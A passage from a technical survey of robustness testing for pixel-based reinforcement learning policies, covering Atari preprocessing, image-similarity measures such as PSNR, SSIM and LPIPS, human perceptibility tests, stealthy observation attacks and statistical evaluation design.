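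The Amidar row shows a weakness of sorting objects by type. Turning the enemies into pigs barely affected the policies with grey images or binary masks, but those with planes lost four-fifths of their score. The pigs probably counted as a new type and so no longer appeared in the plane the policy had learned to associate with enemies. Policies with class masks had no similar drop, so the effect evidently depends on how the objects are sorted.

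No kind of mask restored the policies' performance when all the cars stopped, a change to the game's rules. In Pong, however, masks helped when the opponent stood still. The score of the policy using grey images fell from 21 to −4.4, while the policy using object masks still scored 20. Pong's plain background left little clutter to remove, and the reason for the improvement is unclear.

Blüml and others returned to the subject in 2026 with *Do object channels improve robustness in deep reinforcement learning?*, which Delfosse and colleagues cite as work on combining pixels with object-based input. Combining them keeps details that are lost when objects are reduced to rectangles, such as the colours of the ghosts in MsPacman. It also means that recolouring the game changes the network's input again, so any robustness depends on how much the trained policy relies on the pixels.

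## Measuring whether a change is perceptible

Researchers often describe a visual change as imperceptible without testing whether people can see it. Tekgul and colleagues limited the size of their changes so that neither software nor people would detect them, and He and colleagues set their L2 limit "to ensure imperceptibility". Limiting how much pixel values change does not establish whether people can see the difference. Whether a change is visible is also a separate question from whether it reaches the network and whether a person can still play the game.

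| Change | Can a person see it? | Does it reach the network? | Can a person still play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red object painted green, same grey level | yes | no | yes |
| Whole screen one grey level brighter | almost certainly not | yes | yes |
| Ball painted exactly the colour of the background | yes | yes | no |
| White ball painted olive on a blue background, same grey level as the background | yes | yes | yes |

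The first three rows show that a yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to either of the others. For the olive ball, the answer to all three is yes, but a policy with greyscale input cannot succeed because the ball disappears in greyscale. So when people can play an edited game, as in the studies of recoloured Atari games, this shows only that the game is still playable in colour.

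### Distances between pixel values

The simplest measures compare two images value by value. If $d_i$ is the difference at value $i$ and each image has $n$ values, then

$$L_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } d_i \neq 0, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |d_i|$$

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

L0 counts the changed values, and L∞ is the largest single change. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where a higher value means more similar images. A uniform change of one grey level has an MSE of 1 and a PSNR of 48.1 dB.

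The table applies these measures to an 84 × 84 grey image, which has 7,056 values:

| Change | L0 | L∞ | L2 | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 1 level brighter | 7,056 | 1 | 84 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| One pixel 84 levels brighter | 1 | 84 | 84 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| Two-pixel ball removed, contrast 150 levels | 2 | 150 | 212 | 6.4 | 40.1 dB |
| Every pixel moved up or down by 2.55 levels | 7,056 | 2.55 | 214 | 6.5 | 40.0 dB |

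The first two changes have the same L2, MSE and PSNR, although one is invisible and the other is a bright dot. The FGSM attack in the last row, with a budget of 0.01, has almost the same PSNR as erasing the ball, even though erasing the ball makes many games unplayable. The limit of 1.5 in He et al. corresponds to a PSNR of about 41 dB over the whole stack, so it permits changes of both kinds.

L∞ does separate the rows, but it does not measure how many pixels changed, and L0 does not measure how much they changed. All five measures also ignore position, so scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way would leave every value unchanged. The measures therefore cannot distinguish a missing ball from two equally strong specks in an empty corner.

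In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give blur as the standard example of a change that looks large to people but has a small L2 distance.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For one window it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

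Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows, which is high when they have the same pattern. The constants, usually C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

These constants can make SSIM misleading on the flat backgrounds of Atari games. Brightening a flat area from level 60 to 61 gives an SSIM of 0.9999, but brightening a black area from 0 to 1 gives 0.87. Few people would notice either change, yet the second can give a mostly black game a poor score. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but the software uses the constants for 0 to 255, nearly every pair of images scores close to 1.

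The evidence that SSIM matches human judgement better than PSNR depends on the type of distortion. *Single-sample image-fusion upsampling of fluorescence lifetime images* (2024), a microscopy paper, cites an evaluation in which human scores had a correlation of 0.94 with SSIM and 0.87 with PSNR. Zhang, Isola and colleagues found no advantage for SSIM on their own image set, where it agreed with people's choices 63.1% of the time and L2 agreed 63.2% of the time. Their set includes shifted and warped images, which they point out SSIM was not designed for. Shifts and rotations are also common in tests of policies.

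### One recoloured patch, measured twice

Every one of these measures depends on the stage at which the tester applies it. Suppose a tester recolours a stationary 10 × 10 patch of a raw Atari frame from red (200, 0, 0) to green (0, 102, 0). Each of the 100 pixels contributes 200² + 102² = 50,404 to the sum of squares, and the frame has 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 values, so

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{100 \times 50{,}404}{100{,}800} = 50.0, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{65{,}025}{50.0} = 31.1 \text{ dB}$$

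Both colours round to grey level 60, so nothing is left of the change after greyscale conversion:

| Measure | Raw colour frame | After greyscale conversion and rounding |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 200 values | 0 |
| L∞ | 200 levels | 0 |
| L2 | 2,245 | 0 |
| MSE | 50.0 | 0 |
| PSNR | 31.1 dB | infinite |
| SSIM | depends on how the software handles colour | 1 |

Brightening the whole raw frame by 7 levels gives nearly the same PSNR, 31.2 dB, but that change reaches the network almost intact. The PSNR of a raw frame therefore doesn't show how much of a change the policy receives. SSIM, by contrast, can miss a change that is obvious in the raw frame. If the software converts colour images to grey before comparing them, the patch scores a perfect 1 even though the recolouring is easy to see.

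A paper that reports PSNR also has to state the region it covers and the divisor used for the MSE. The PSNR over the patch alone is 5.9 dB, because no unchanged pixels lower the average error. Dividing by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values triples the MSE to 150 and lowers the full-frame PSNR to 26.4 dB.

### LPIPS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a vision network when it processes each image. The network, called the backbone, has usually learned to recognise objects in photographs. The distance is

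$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

At each position in a layer, the backbone produces a vector of activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales each image's vector to unit length, subtracts one from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight and sums the squares. It then averages these sums over all positions in the layer and adds the layers' averages to get the distance, which is 0 for identical images.

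Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of 64 × 64 colour patches, mostly from photographs. People saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as its backbone matched these choices 69.8% of the time. One person's choices matched other people's 73.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The same backbone without fitted weights reached 68.9%, so nearly all of the gain over L2 came from the network rather than the human data.

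The advantage of LPIPS is smaller or absent on other images. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.74 between LPIPS and human ratings on a set of larger photographs, slightly below the 0.78 for a multi-scale version of SSIM. *GigaBench* (2026) compared methods of enlarging very large images by factors of four and eight. People ranked the classic methods first, but LPIPS scores gave the same order of method families as PSNR, with hybrid methods first.

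Unlike photographs, Atari frames have flat colours, hard edges and objects a few pixels wide. LPIPS was also developed on small images, but its 64 × 64 patches are fragments of photographs, whereas an 84 × 84 Atari frame shows the whole game screen. The agreement figures for photographs therefore may not apply to Atari frames.

### What to decide before running LPIPS on a game

A tester first has to choose whether to compute LPIPS on the raw colour frame or on the network input. On the raw frame, LPIPS estimates how different the screen looks to a person. On the network input, it compares images that no player sees, using a different network from the policy's. The recoloured patch would have a positive distance on the raw frame and zero distance on the network input. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) uses LPIPS to measure imperceptibility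 for Atari policies, so interpreting its results depends on which images were compared.

*Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the official package's PyPI page, lists AlexNet (the default), VGG and SqueezeNet as backbones and includes a request that users report the software version. The backbones have different layers and weights, so a distance of 0.1 with one is not equivalent to 0.1 with another.

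The package requires three colour channels scaled from −1 to 1. Copying a grey image into all three channels produces an ordinary grey picture, whereas filling them with three successive game images would produce coloured ghosting around moving objects. Passing in pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an easy mistake, halves the contrast of the picture the backbone receives and turns black into mid-grey.

Image size also affects the result. Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, the documentation of another implementation, notes that the minimum size depends on the backbone. AlexNet's first filters cover 11 × 11 pixels, about an eighth of the width of an 84 × 84 image, and its third layer has only a 4 × 4 grid of positions. Tripling the image's width and height makes that grid 14 × 14, so the same object affects different filters and a different share of the positions. How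 the image is enlarged matters too, because copying pixels keeps edges hard and interpolation softens them.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) avoided enlarging images by cropping them and cutting them into 64 × 64 patches, the size used in fitting. An 84 × 84 image has room for only one patch of that size. A central crop would discard 42% of the image and could cut off the paddles in Pong, which are near the sides.

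### Small distances that change the game

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent comparison. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. SHIFT produces realistic game images with errors relevant to the policy's choice. In a driving simulator, for example, it removed pedestrians from a crossing.

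In Freeway, SHIFT was compared with simpler changes. The policy had its own diffusion model to clean up its input, which helps explain why noise did little harm.

| Change | Score | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 1 level | 30.0 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, up to 15 levels | 29.0 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 0.605 | 0.074 |
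| SHIFT-O, based on the true past frames | 21.8 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I, based on its own earlier fake frames | 10.6 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

By SSIM, the one-pixel shift is a larger change than 15-level noise, but the LPIPS distance for the noise is more than twice that for the shift. LPIPS probably matches human judgment better here, because a slightly shifted picture still looks clean.

Both measures rate SHIFT-O images as close to the originals as images with one-level noise, yet SHIFT-O lowered the policy's score by about eight more points. Moving or removing a small object changes few pixels, and both measures average over the whole image, so a near-zero distance does not establish that the picture still has the same meaning. A person comparing the two frames side by side might notice a missing pedestrian at once, but someone who saw only the altered frame would have no reason to expect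 a pedestrian there.

### Adversarial changes to the measure itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can also compute small changes that distort its result. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes that moved the network's activations as far as possible while altering no pixel by more than 0.05, or 12.75 levels. Nearly all the altered test photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from the originals, a level that earlier work had linked to visible differences. The researchers consider changes of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, which is plausible in a textured photograph but doubtful on a flat Atari background. The result is therefore better evidence that LPIPS can be inflated than that players would not notice such changes in a game.

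For distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS's agreement with people's choices fell from 83.5% to about 70% when attacks changed pixels by up to 8 levels. R-LPIPS, a version fitted with adversarial training, raised agreement under the same attacks to about 75%. Its agreement without attacks was 83.0%.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested a wider range of measures. They took 12,227 cases in which every rater had chosen the same image as closer to the original, then altered that image until the measure ranked the other one closer. Every measure was vulnerable. In one example, a root-mean-square change of 2.1 grey levels was enough to reverse the LPIPS ranking. *LipSim* (2023) reports that a tiny change halved the accuracy of DreamSim, a more recent learned measure, and that a larger one reduced it to zero.

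LPIPS and the policy both use convolutional networks and may respond to some of the same patterns, so an attack on the policy may also raise the LPIPS distance without targeting it. A simple check is to compute LPIPS for random noise with the same L∞ and L2 norms as the attack. If the attack's distance is much higher, the tester should find out whether people also see the attack more easily than the noise before calling it more visible.

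### Testing with people

A forced-choice test is the most direct way to measure visibility. The tester shows the original and the changed version in random order and asks which one is changed. Someone who sees no difference is right half the time, on average. The detection threshold is often defined as the strength of change at which people are right 75% of the time. The tester can estimate it by measuring accuracy at several strengths above and below the threshold and fitting a curve to the results.

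When a test has few trials, a negative result is weak evidence that the change is invisible. In 40 trials, a person who guesses gets 26 or more right about 4% of the time, so 26 is a reasonable cut-off for evidence of detection. But someone who notices the change often enough to be right 60% of the time reaches 26 in only about a third of such tests.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues' main test also used forced choice, but it asked people which of two distorted images was closer to the original. People spent about three seconds on each answer. Their answers rank the distortions but don't show whether either is invisible. To test that, the researchers ran a second test in which people saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and judged whether they were the same.

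Each person in the second test judged 160 test pairs and 40 control pairs (32 identical and 8 with obvious noise). People called 27.9% of the test pairs and 70.4% of the controls "same". If they caught all the noisy controls, they correctly called about 88% of the identical pairs "same" and reported a difference in the other 12%. Without identical pairs as controls, a tester would count these false alarms as detections.

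A one-pixel shift of the shields in Space Invaders is easy to see when a tester switches between the original and changed frames with no gap, because the shields appear to jump. Players have no original to switch back to, so this comparison does not measure whether they would notice the shift. A claim that they would not notice it needs a test during play.

Experimenters also have to fix the display size. On a screen 20 cm high viewed from 60 cm, one row of a raw Atari frame spans about 5.5 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Someone with normal sight can resolve about one minute. If the frame appears at its original size on a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, a row spans only 1.4 minutes, and fine changes are much harder to see. Zhang, Isola and colleagues recruited people online, where screen size and viewing distance vary. Experimenters testing red-green recolouring should also record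 whether participants are colour-blind.

Motion can make a change easier or harder to see. Noise recomputed for every frame flickers, which a paused image does not show. A fixed overlay stays still while objects move behind it. The clip therefore has to run at game speed, with the change applied exactly as in the policy's test. For a change at the network input, the best available clip shows the processed images at 15 per second, although ordinary players never see these images.

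### Detection from a sequence

A frame can look perfectly normal and still be suspicious because of what came before it. If an attacker replaces the current Pong frame with one from ten seconds earlier, the picture contains no noise, but the ball jumps. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore define detectability over whole sequences of observations and actions. They limit an attack by

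$$\text{KL}(\rho_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attacked}}) = \sum_\tau \rho_{\text{clean}}(\tau) \log \frac{\rho_{\text{clean}}(\tau)}{\rho_{\text{attacked}}(\tau)} \leq \epsilon$$

Here ρ(τ) is the probability that the policy experiences the sequence τ. If the measure is zero, every sequence is equally likely with and without the attack, so no detector can do better than guessing, no matter how much the observations differ from the true state of the game.

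Their smallest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the policy's expected return from 1 to 0, but the policy then observes A two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. An attacker who always shows B in place of A, and shows A in place of B half the time, keeps the observed frequencies at 1/3 and 2/3 and still reduces the return to 1/6.

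The same idea worked in CartPole, where the policy moves a cart to balance a pole. The attacker showed the policy a mirrored starting position and then simulated a normal episode from there. The average return fell from 500 to 30. An automatic detector flagged 3.1% of attacked episodes and 3.2% of normal ones.

For the human test, ten graduate-level students watched a normal video of each task and then judged whether further videos showed the same system. Each student saw 18 clips of Pendulum, 100 frames long, and 24 clips of CartPole, 10 frames long. The clips included normal episodes, an illusory attack that the researchers trained to stay below a detection limit, and two conventional attacks, SA-MDP and MNP. These are the percentages that the students marked as suspicious:

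| Clip | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% |
| MNP | not applicable | 83.3% |

The high rate for normal clips shows why a detection rate means little by itself. A standard correction is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Over both tasks, d′ is 1.3 for SA-MDP and about −0.05 for the illusory attack, where zero means no ability to tell attacked clips from normal ones.

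The students clearly detected the conventional attacks, but the evidence that they could not detect the illusory one is weaker. The percentages fit 54 answers per cell, which corresponds to nine students, not ten, and every published standard deviation is exactly a third of its mean, which looks like a calculation error. With about 108 answers per condition over both tasks, the data are still consistent with a true detection rate roughly 11 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Longer clips might also have given the students more evidence. The study did not test pixel noise or recolouring, because the attacks altered measurements such as positions and angles, which the software then drew as videos.

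SHIFT-I extends the idea to images by generating a false but continuous game, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single look at the true state would expose it. SHIFT-O stays close to the true frames, but an object may vanish from one frame to the next. Sun and colleagues argue that no current attack does well on all three of their criteria: changing the meaning of the image, fitting the preceding frames and staying close to the truth.

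The measures of stealth are less convincing than the attack itself. One measure is the error when a separate network reconstructs an altered image, but SHIFT uses the same kind of error to steer its images, so a low value is partly a result of the method's design. Another is the distance between successive altered frames. In Freeway, this was 0.00080 for the one-degree rotation and 0.00084 for SHIFT-I, with uncertainties of 0.0002. A constant rotation tilts every frame equally, so it barely affects the difference between neighbouring frames, even if a viewer can see at once that the whole road is crooked.

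## Running the test so that preprocessing and policy can be told apart

The score alone does not show how a policy coped with a change that is visible to people. The score may hold steady because of the preprocessing, or fall because no policy could have handled the change. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to check what reached the network before interpreting the score, and sometimes train new policies on the changed game.

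### Recording the pipeline

The record should come from the code that ran, because published descriptions can contradict themselves. Delfosse and colleagues list merging the last two frames among JAXtari's preprocessing steps, but also write that the software typically renders only every fourth frame, which would leave nothing to merge. Whether frames are merged affects which brief flashes reach the network.

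*GenPA* (2026), a paper on robot policies built from image generators, gives a more useful description, including the resizing method (bilinear with smoothing) and the image size at each stage. In one set of tasks, the software resizes every camera image to 240 × 320 pixels and later resizes the main view again, to 192 × 256, so a reader who knew only the final size would miss the first step.

The tester then plays a few ordinary episodes and saves every raw frame, network input, action and reward, along with the random seeds. A minute of Atari play takes up about 360 megabytes uncompressed. Running the saved frames through the recorded pipeline should reproduce the saved inputs exactly, and if it doesn't, the recorded pipeline is missing a step.

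*VeloLoop* (2026) describes a similar check for a robot arm. The main offline evaluation used stored images preprocessed in the same way as the training images, so it could not have revealed a mismatch with the live cameras. The researchers therefore also ran the original videos through the software that the robot would use.

### Computing the processed difference

The tester has to use the same actions in the changed and unchanged games when comparing their network inputs. If the policy plays each version freely, the games reach different states after the first different action, and the inputs then differ for reasons unrelated to the visual change.

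For an edit to the raw frame, the software can preprocess both the original and the edited frame at every step. For an edit to the scene, a second, unmodified copy of the game can replay the same actions. It is useful to report the share of decisions with any difference, along with the largest and average differences in grey levels. The comparison should continue throughout the scored episodes, because new objects or colours may produce a difference later even if there was none in the first minute of play.

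The tester also has to state where the change enters. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) halved the brightness values of the camera images before the policy's own preprocessing and left the scene's lighting unchanged. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole et al., 2026) tested a four-legged robot that receives depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance. It added corruptions after cropping the image but before limiting distances to 2 metres and resizing. Noise of 15 centimetres therefore had no effect on surfaces well beyond 2 metres, because the limit set them all to the same value. The same noise added after the limit would have reached the network.

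Two control runs catch many mistakes. In the first, the strength of the visual change is set to zero, and every input and score should match the ordinary run. In the second, the whole image is blacked out, and the score should fall to what a blind policy would earn. If it doesn't, the saved inputs show whether the black image reached the network. If the black image did reach the network, the policy is relying on memorized behavior instead of the image.

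### Playing matched episodes

The policy next plays full episodes of both versions with the same seeds, so that each pair begins in the same way. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain in precision for n pairs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{paired}) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{independent}) - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(S_{\text{clean}}, S_{\text{changed}})$$

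If scores have the same variance in both versions and a correlation of ρ, pairing gives the same precision as running 1/(1 − ρ) times as many episodes with independent seeds. That is twice as many at a correlation of 0.5 and ten times as many at 0.9. In Sharma's economic simulation, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but each seed fixed an entire training run. Pairing probably helps less in Atari because episodes diverge once the policy acts differently. If the correlation were negative, pairing would be less precise than using independent seeds.

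*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate seeds for the environment and the agent. A visual change that uses random numbers needs a third seed, because if the noise draws from the same random stream as the game, adding noise also changes when enemies appear. Fang and colleagues fixed a seed for each episode so that every method faced the same sequence of corruptions. Yang and colleagues used the same 100 seeds for every method but excluded episodes that ended in software errors. A tester who excludes episodes has to drop the same seeds for all methods so that each method is still compared on the same episodes.

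### Retraining on the changed game

If the score falls, the tester trains new policies from scratch on the changed version, with the same code, settings and amount of practice as the originals. The share of the loss that retraining repairs is

$$\text{repaired share} = \frac{S_{\text{retrained}} - S_{\text{changed}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{changed}}}$$

For example, if a policy scores 100 on the original game and 40 on the changed one, and retrained policies score 85 on the changed one, retraining has recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, or 75%. In Freeway, retraining with black cars recovered all of the lost points.

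The original and retrained policies need the same rule for choosing which version of the network to test. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared reporting the final score with reporting the best score reached during training. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, this choice changed the results by more than the real difference between two methods. If a tester compared the best versions of the retrained policies with the final versions of the original ones, retraining could appear to fix a problem that it had not fixed.

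Retraining takes by far the most compute. Delfosse and colleagues used 180 GPU-hours for their main learning curves, but only two to test the trained policies on modified games.

### Reading the outcomes

| Processed difference | Score on the changed game | After retraining | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | not needed | nothing about the network |
| none | changed | not needed | altered rules, a bug or chance |
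| present | lower | recovers | a brittle policy |
| present | lower | stays low | lost information or failed training |
| present | unchanged | not needed | robustness, if the policy needed the image |

If the original and changed images are identical after preprocessing and the score stays the same, any other network would also have passed the test. The result still shows that the preprocessing protects against this change, which may matter to users of the whole system.

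If the score changes but the processed frames do not, the tester searches the saved episodes for the first step at which they differ. With matched seeds and deterministic software, identical inputs should produce identical scores, so even a one-point gap needs an explanation. If the actions match but the rewards don't, the edit has changed the game's rules. If the inputs match but the actions don't, some source of randomness is probably unseeded. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seed may not remove all randomness, because calculations on graphics processors can vary between runs. Chance is a reasonable explanation only after these checks, and repeated runs of the unmodified game show how large its effect is.

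If retraining restores a fallen score, the changed images still contained the information a policy needed, and the original policy failed to use it. A different policy that succeeds on the same images can show this without retraining. Kirdwichai and colleagues placed tall pillars beside the hurdles their robot had to cross, without hiding the hurdles or changing the best route. Two earlier designs cleared plain hurdles in nine of ten trials but failed all ten with pillars. Kirdwichai and colleagues' own policy succeeded in all five of its trials with pillars, although it had not trained with them either.

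A drop in performance that remains after retraining suggests that the preprocessing removed something essential, but the training may also have failed, as it did in Kangaroo without monkeys. To check for this, the tester can look at the learning curves, train for longer, or continue training the original policy on the changed game.

A check that needs less compute is to train a small network to predict a known detail, such as the ball's position, from the saved network inputs. If it predicts the ball well in new episodes, the inputs still contain the information and the retraining probably failed. If it predicts poorly, the information was more likely lost, though a larger network might still recover it. The clearest evidence of lost information is a pair of game states that require different actions but produce exactly the same input.

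The remaining possibility is that the visual change still alters the image after preprocessing, but the score does not drop. This is the only result that supports a claim of robustness, provided that the policy needs the image, which the black-screen run can show.

### A grid of eight tests

A small grid of tests can show how much of a result is due to each part of the pipeline. The grid covers every combination of grey or colour input, area or plain bilinear resizing, and noise added to the raw frame or to the network input. The four combinations of colour and resizing should all produce 84 × 84 images, since a different resolution would also change the size of the network. Colour input increases the number of weights in the standard network by only about 1%.

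Suppose the tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to every value. On a flat mid-grey background, with the usual merging of two frames, this much reaches the network:

| Input and resizing | Noise left from the raw frame | Brightening from merging | Noise added to the network input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, area | 2.2 levels | 3.8 levels | 10 levels |
| Grey, plain bilinear | 3.6 | 3.8 | 10 |
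| Colour, area | 3.3 per channel | 5.6 | 10 per channel |
| Colour, plain bilinear | 5.3 per channel | 5.6 | 10 per channel |

Comparing noise on the raw frame with noise on the network input isolates the effect of preprocessing, because both tests use the same trained policy. If the policy keeps its score with raw-frame noise but loses half of it with network-input noise, preprocessing was reducing the effect of the raw-frame noise. To check the software, the tester can compute how editing the raw frame changes the network input, then add that change to the clean network input at each step. This must give exactly the same result as editing the raw frame.

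Comparing area and bilinear resizing requires separately trained policies. When noise is added to the raw frames, the bilinear policies receive about 60% more of it than the area policies. When noise is added to the network input, both groups receive the same amount, so any gap in their scores comes from the trained networks. Subtracting this gap from the raw-frame gap estimates the effect of resizing, but only roughly, because scores rarely fall in proportion to the noise.

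Even when the noise at the network input is equal, the test is easier for a colour policy than for a grey one if the colour policy has learned to combine the channels. A network with colour input receives three noisy values for each pixel and can average them, whereas a network with grey input receives only one.

With ten policies per pipeline, the grid takes 40 training runs before any retraining. Retraining for all eight combinations adds 80, making 120 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five standard runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days, or about four per run. At that rate, the full grid would take 480 GPU-days. JAXtari trained pixel-based policies for twice as many game steps in an average of 32 minutes each, so at that speed the 120 runs would take 64 hours on one graphics processor.

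The real saving would be smaller, because that speed came from drawing scenes directly at 84 × 84, whereas a raw-frame test has to draw the full frame and then resize it. The tester can reduce the computation by retraining only where the score fell, or by starting with one game and fewer policies.

### Seeds, episodes and intervals

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of one policy's score. A claim about a training method also needs several independently trained policies, and extra episodes can't replace them. Suppose the average scores of different policies have a standard deviation of 10, and single episodes of one policy have a standard deviation of 20. Testing three policies for 100 episodes each gives a standard error of 5.9 for the overall average. Testing ten policies for 30 episodes each reduces it to 3.4 with the same total of 300 episodes.

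In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that confidence intervals on simulated control tasks with safety limits narrowed quickly up to five training seeds and slowly beyond that. They settled on ten seeds with 128 test episodes.

Estimating a success rate takes many episodes because each episode only shows success or failure. *RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, gives a 95% interval of about ±30 percentage points for ten episodes when the success rate is near 50%. With 100 episodes, the interval narrows to about ±10 points.

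For results over many games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling the normalised scores from all games and training runs and reporting their interquartile mean. This mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so one game with an enormous score can't dominate it, and it is more precise than the median.

In a robustness test, however, the scores that the interquartile mean discards may be the important ones. Suppose eight policies keep 0, 0, 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100% of their scores after a change. The interquartile mean is 92.5%, although a quarter of the policies have failed completely. The ordinary mean is 71%. A plot of the share of runs above each score, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, would show the two failures.

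A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty. For each game, it draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, then calculates the interquartile mean over all games. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In a robustness test, each draw should keep a policy's scores with and without the visual change together, because the test measures how much that same policy's score drops.

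These intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per game but were too narrow with three, which allow only ten different sets of runs to be drawn for each game. Delfosse and colleagues used this method with three seeds for JAXtari, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

Scores near the minimum or maximum can hide differences between policies. Two policies may both reach Pong's maximum score of 21 under a mild change, yet one may fail if the change is slightly stronger. Han, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) got scores near the minimum in *FlowScope*, where they trained surgical-robot policies on a difficult needle-passing task. Without pretraining, a policy completed an average of 0.34 out of three stages when it learned from all the demonstrations, and 0.48 when it learned from half of them. They consider this comparison uninformative because both results are so close to zero. Testing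 several strengths of a change makes it more likely that some scores fall between the extremes.

A summary measure can also create a ceiling. Agarwal and colleagues' optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, and any score above the target counts as a gap of zero. If the target is human performance, a policy that drops from five times the human score to twice the human score has a gap of zero before and after the drop.

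### Errors on single frames

Testing a policy on recorded frames takes much less compute than having it play full games. The tester shows it each frame with and without a change and measures how much its chosen actions differ. But the policy's actions don't affect which recorded frame comes next. In a game, one wrong move can lead to an unfamiliar position, where further mistakes are more likely.

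Even without that effect, small error rates compound over an episode. If each decision has a 1% chance of ending the episode, a policy survives 100 decisions 37% of the time, compared with 61% if the chance is 0.5%. A difference of half a percentage point in single-frame accuracy can therefore have a large effect on the score. But a visual change may also alter many actions that make no difference to the game.

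Han and colleagues found a clear example with a real surgical robot in November 2026. Their policies learned from human demonstrations, not by trial and error. One had first trained on surgical videos to predict how points in the scene would move in three dimensions, and another had no such pretraining. The pretrained policy picked up a needle in 90% of 50 trials, compared with 54% for the other. But on recorded frames, their position errors were nearly identical, at 0.30 and 0.31 millimetres per step.

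The researchers also applied 12 image changes, including blur, noise, colour shifts and a patch covering 15% of the picture, to 400 recorded frames. The changes increased the position error by an average of 0.19 millimetres for the pretrained policy and 0.20 for the other, so the two were about equally robust by this measure.

The robot trials used ordinary images, so they don't show which policy would cope better with blur or noise during a task. They do show that policies with similar errors on recorded frames, with or without visual changes, can perform very differently on the robot. The 50 trials also came from five stages of a single training run per policy, so the gap in performance may be partly due to chance differences in training.

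Averages over recorded frames can also hide a serious failure. In the *VeloLoop* check, the average error over six episodes was 3.76 degrees per joint, better than the 4.78 degrees from holding the arm still. But in one episode the error was 8.49 degrees, because the policy was aiming for the wrong block position. The real robot missed grasps in the same way.

Single-frame errors are still useful for choosing which changes to test in full, as they were for motion blur and low light in Fang and colleagues' robot experiments.

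### Policies that trained on altered images

Many policies are trained on deliberately altered images, a technique called data augmentation. Testing them with the same alterations measures how well that training worked, and the result may be of little use for evaluating the network designs or training methods the tester wanted to compare.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which trains an otherwise standard learning method on images that have been randomly cropped, rotated, recoloured or partly covered. On DeepMind Control tasks, RAD raised the performance of a standard pixel-based method fourfold. Augmentation can therefore affect both the clean score and how much the score drops under a visual change, and the usual robustness measures depend on both.

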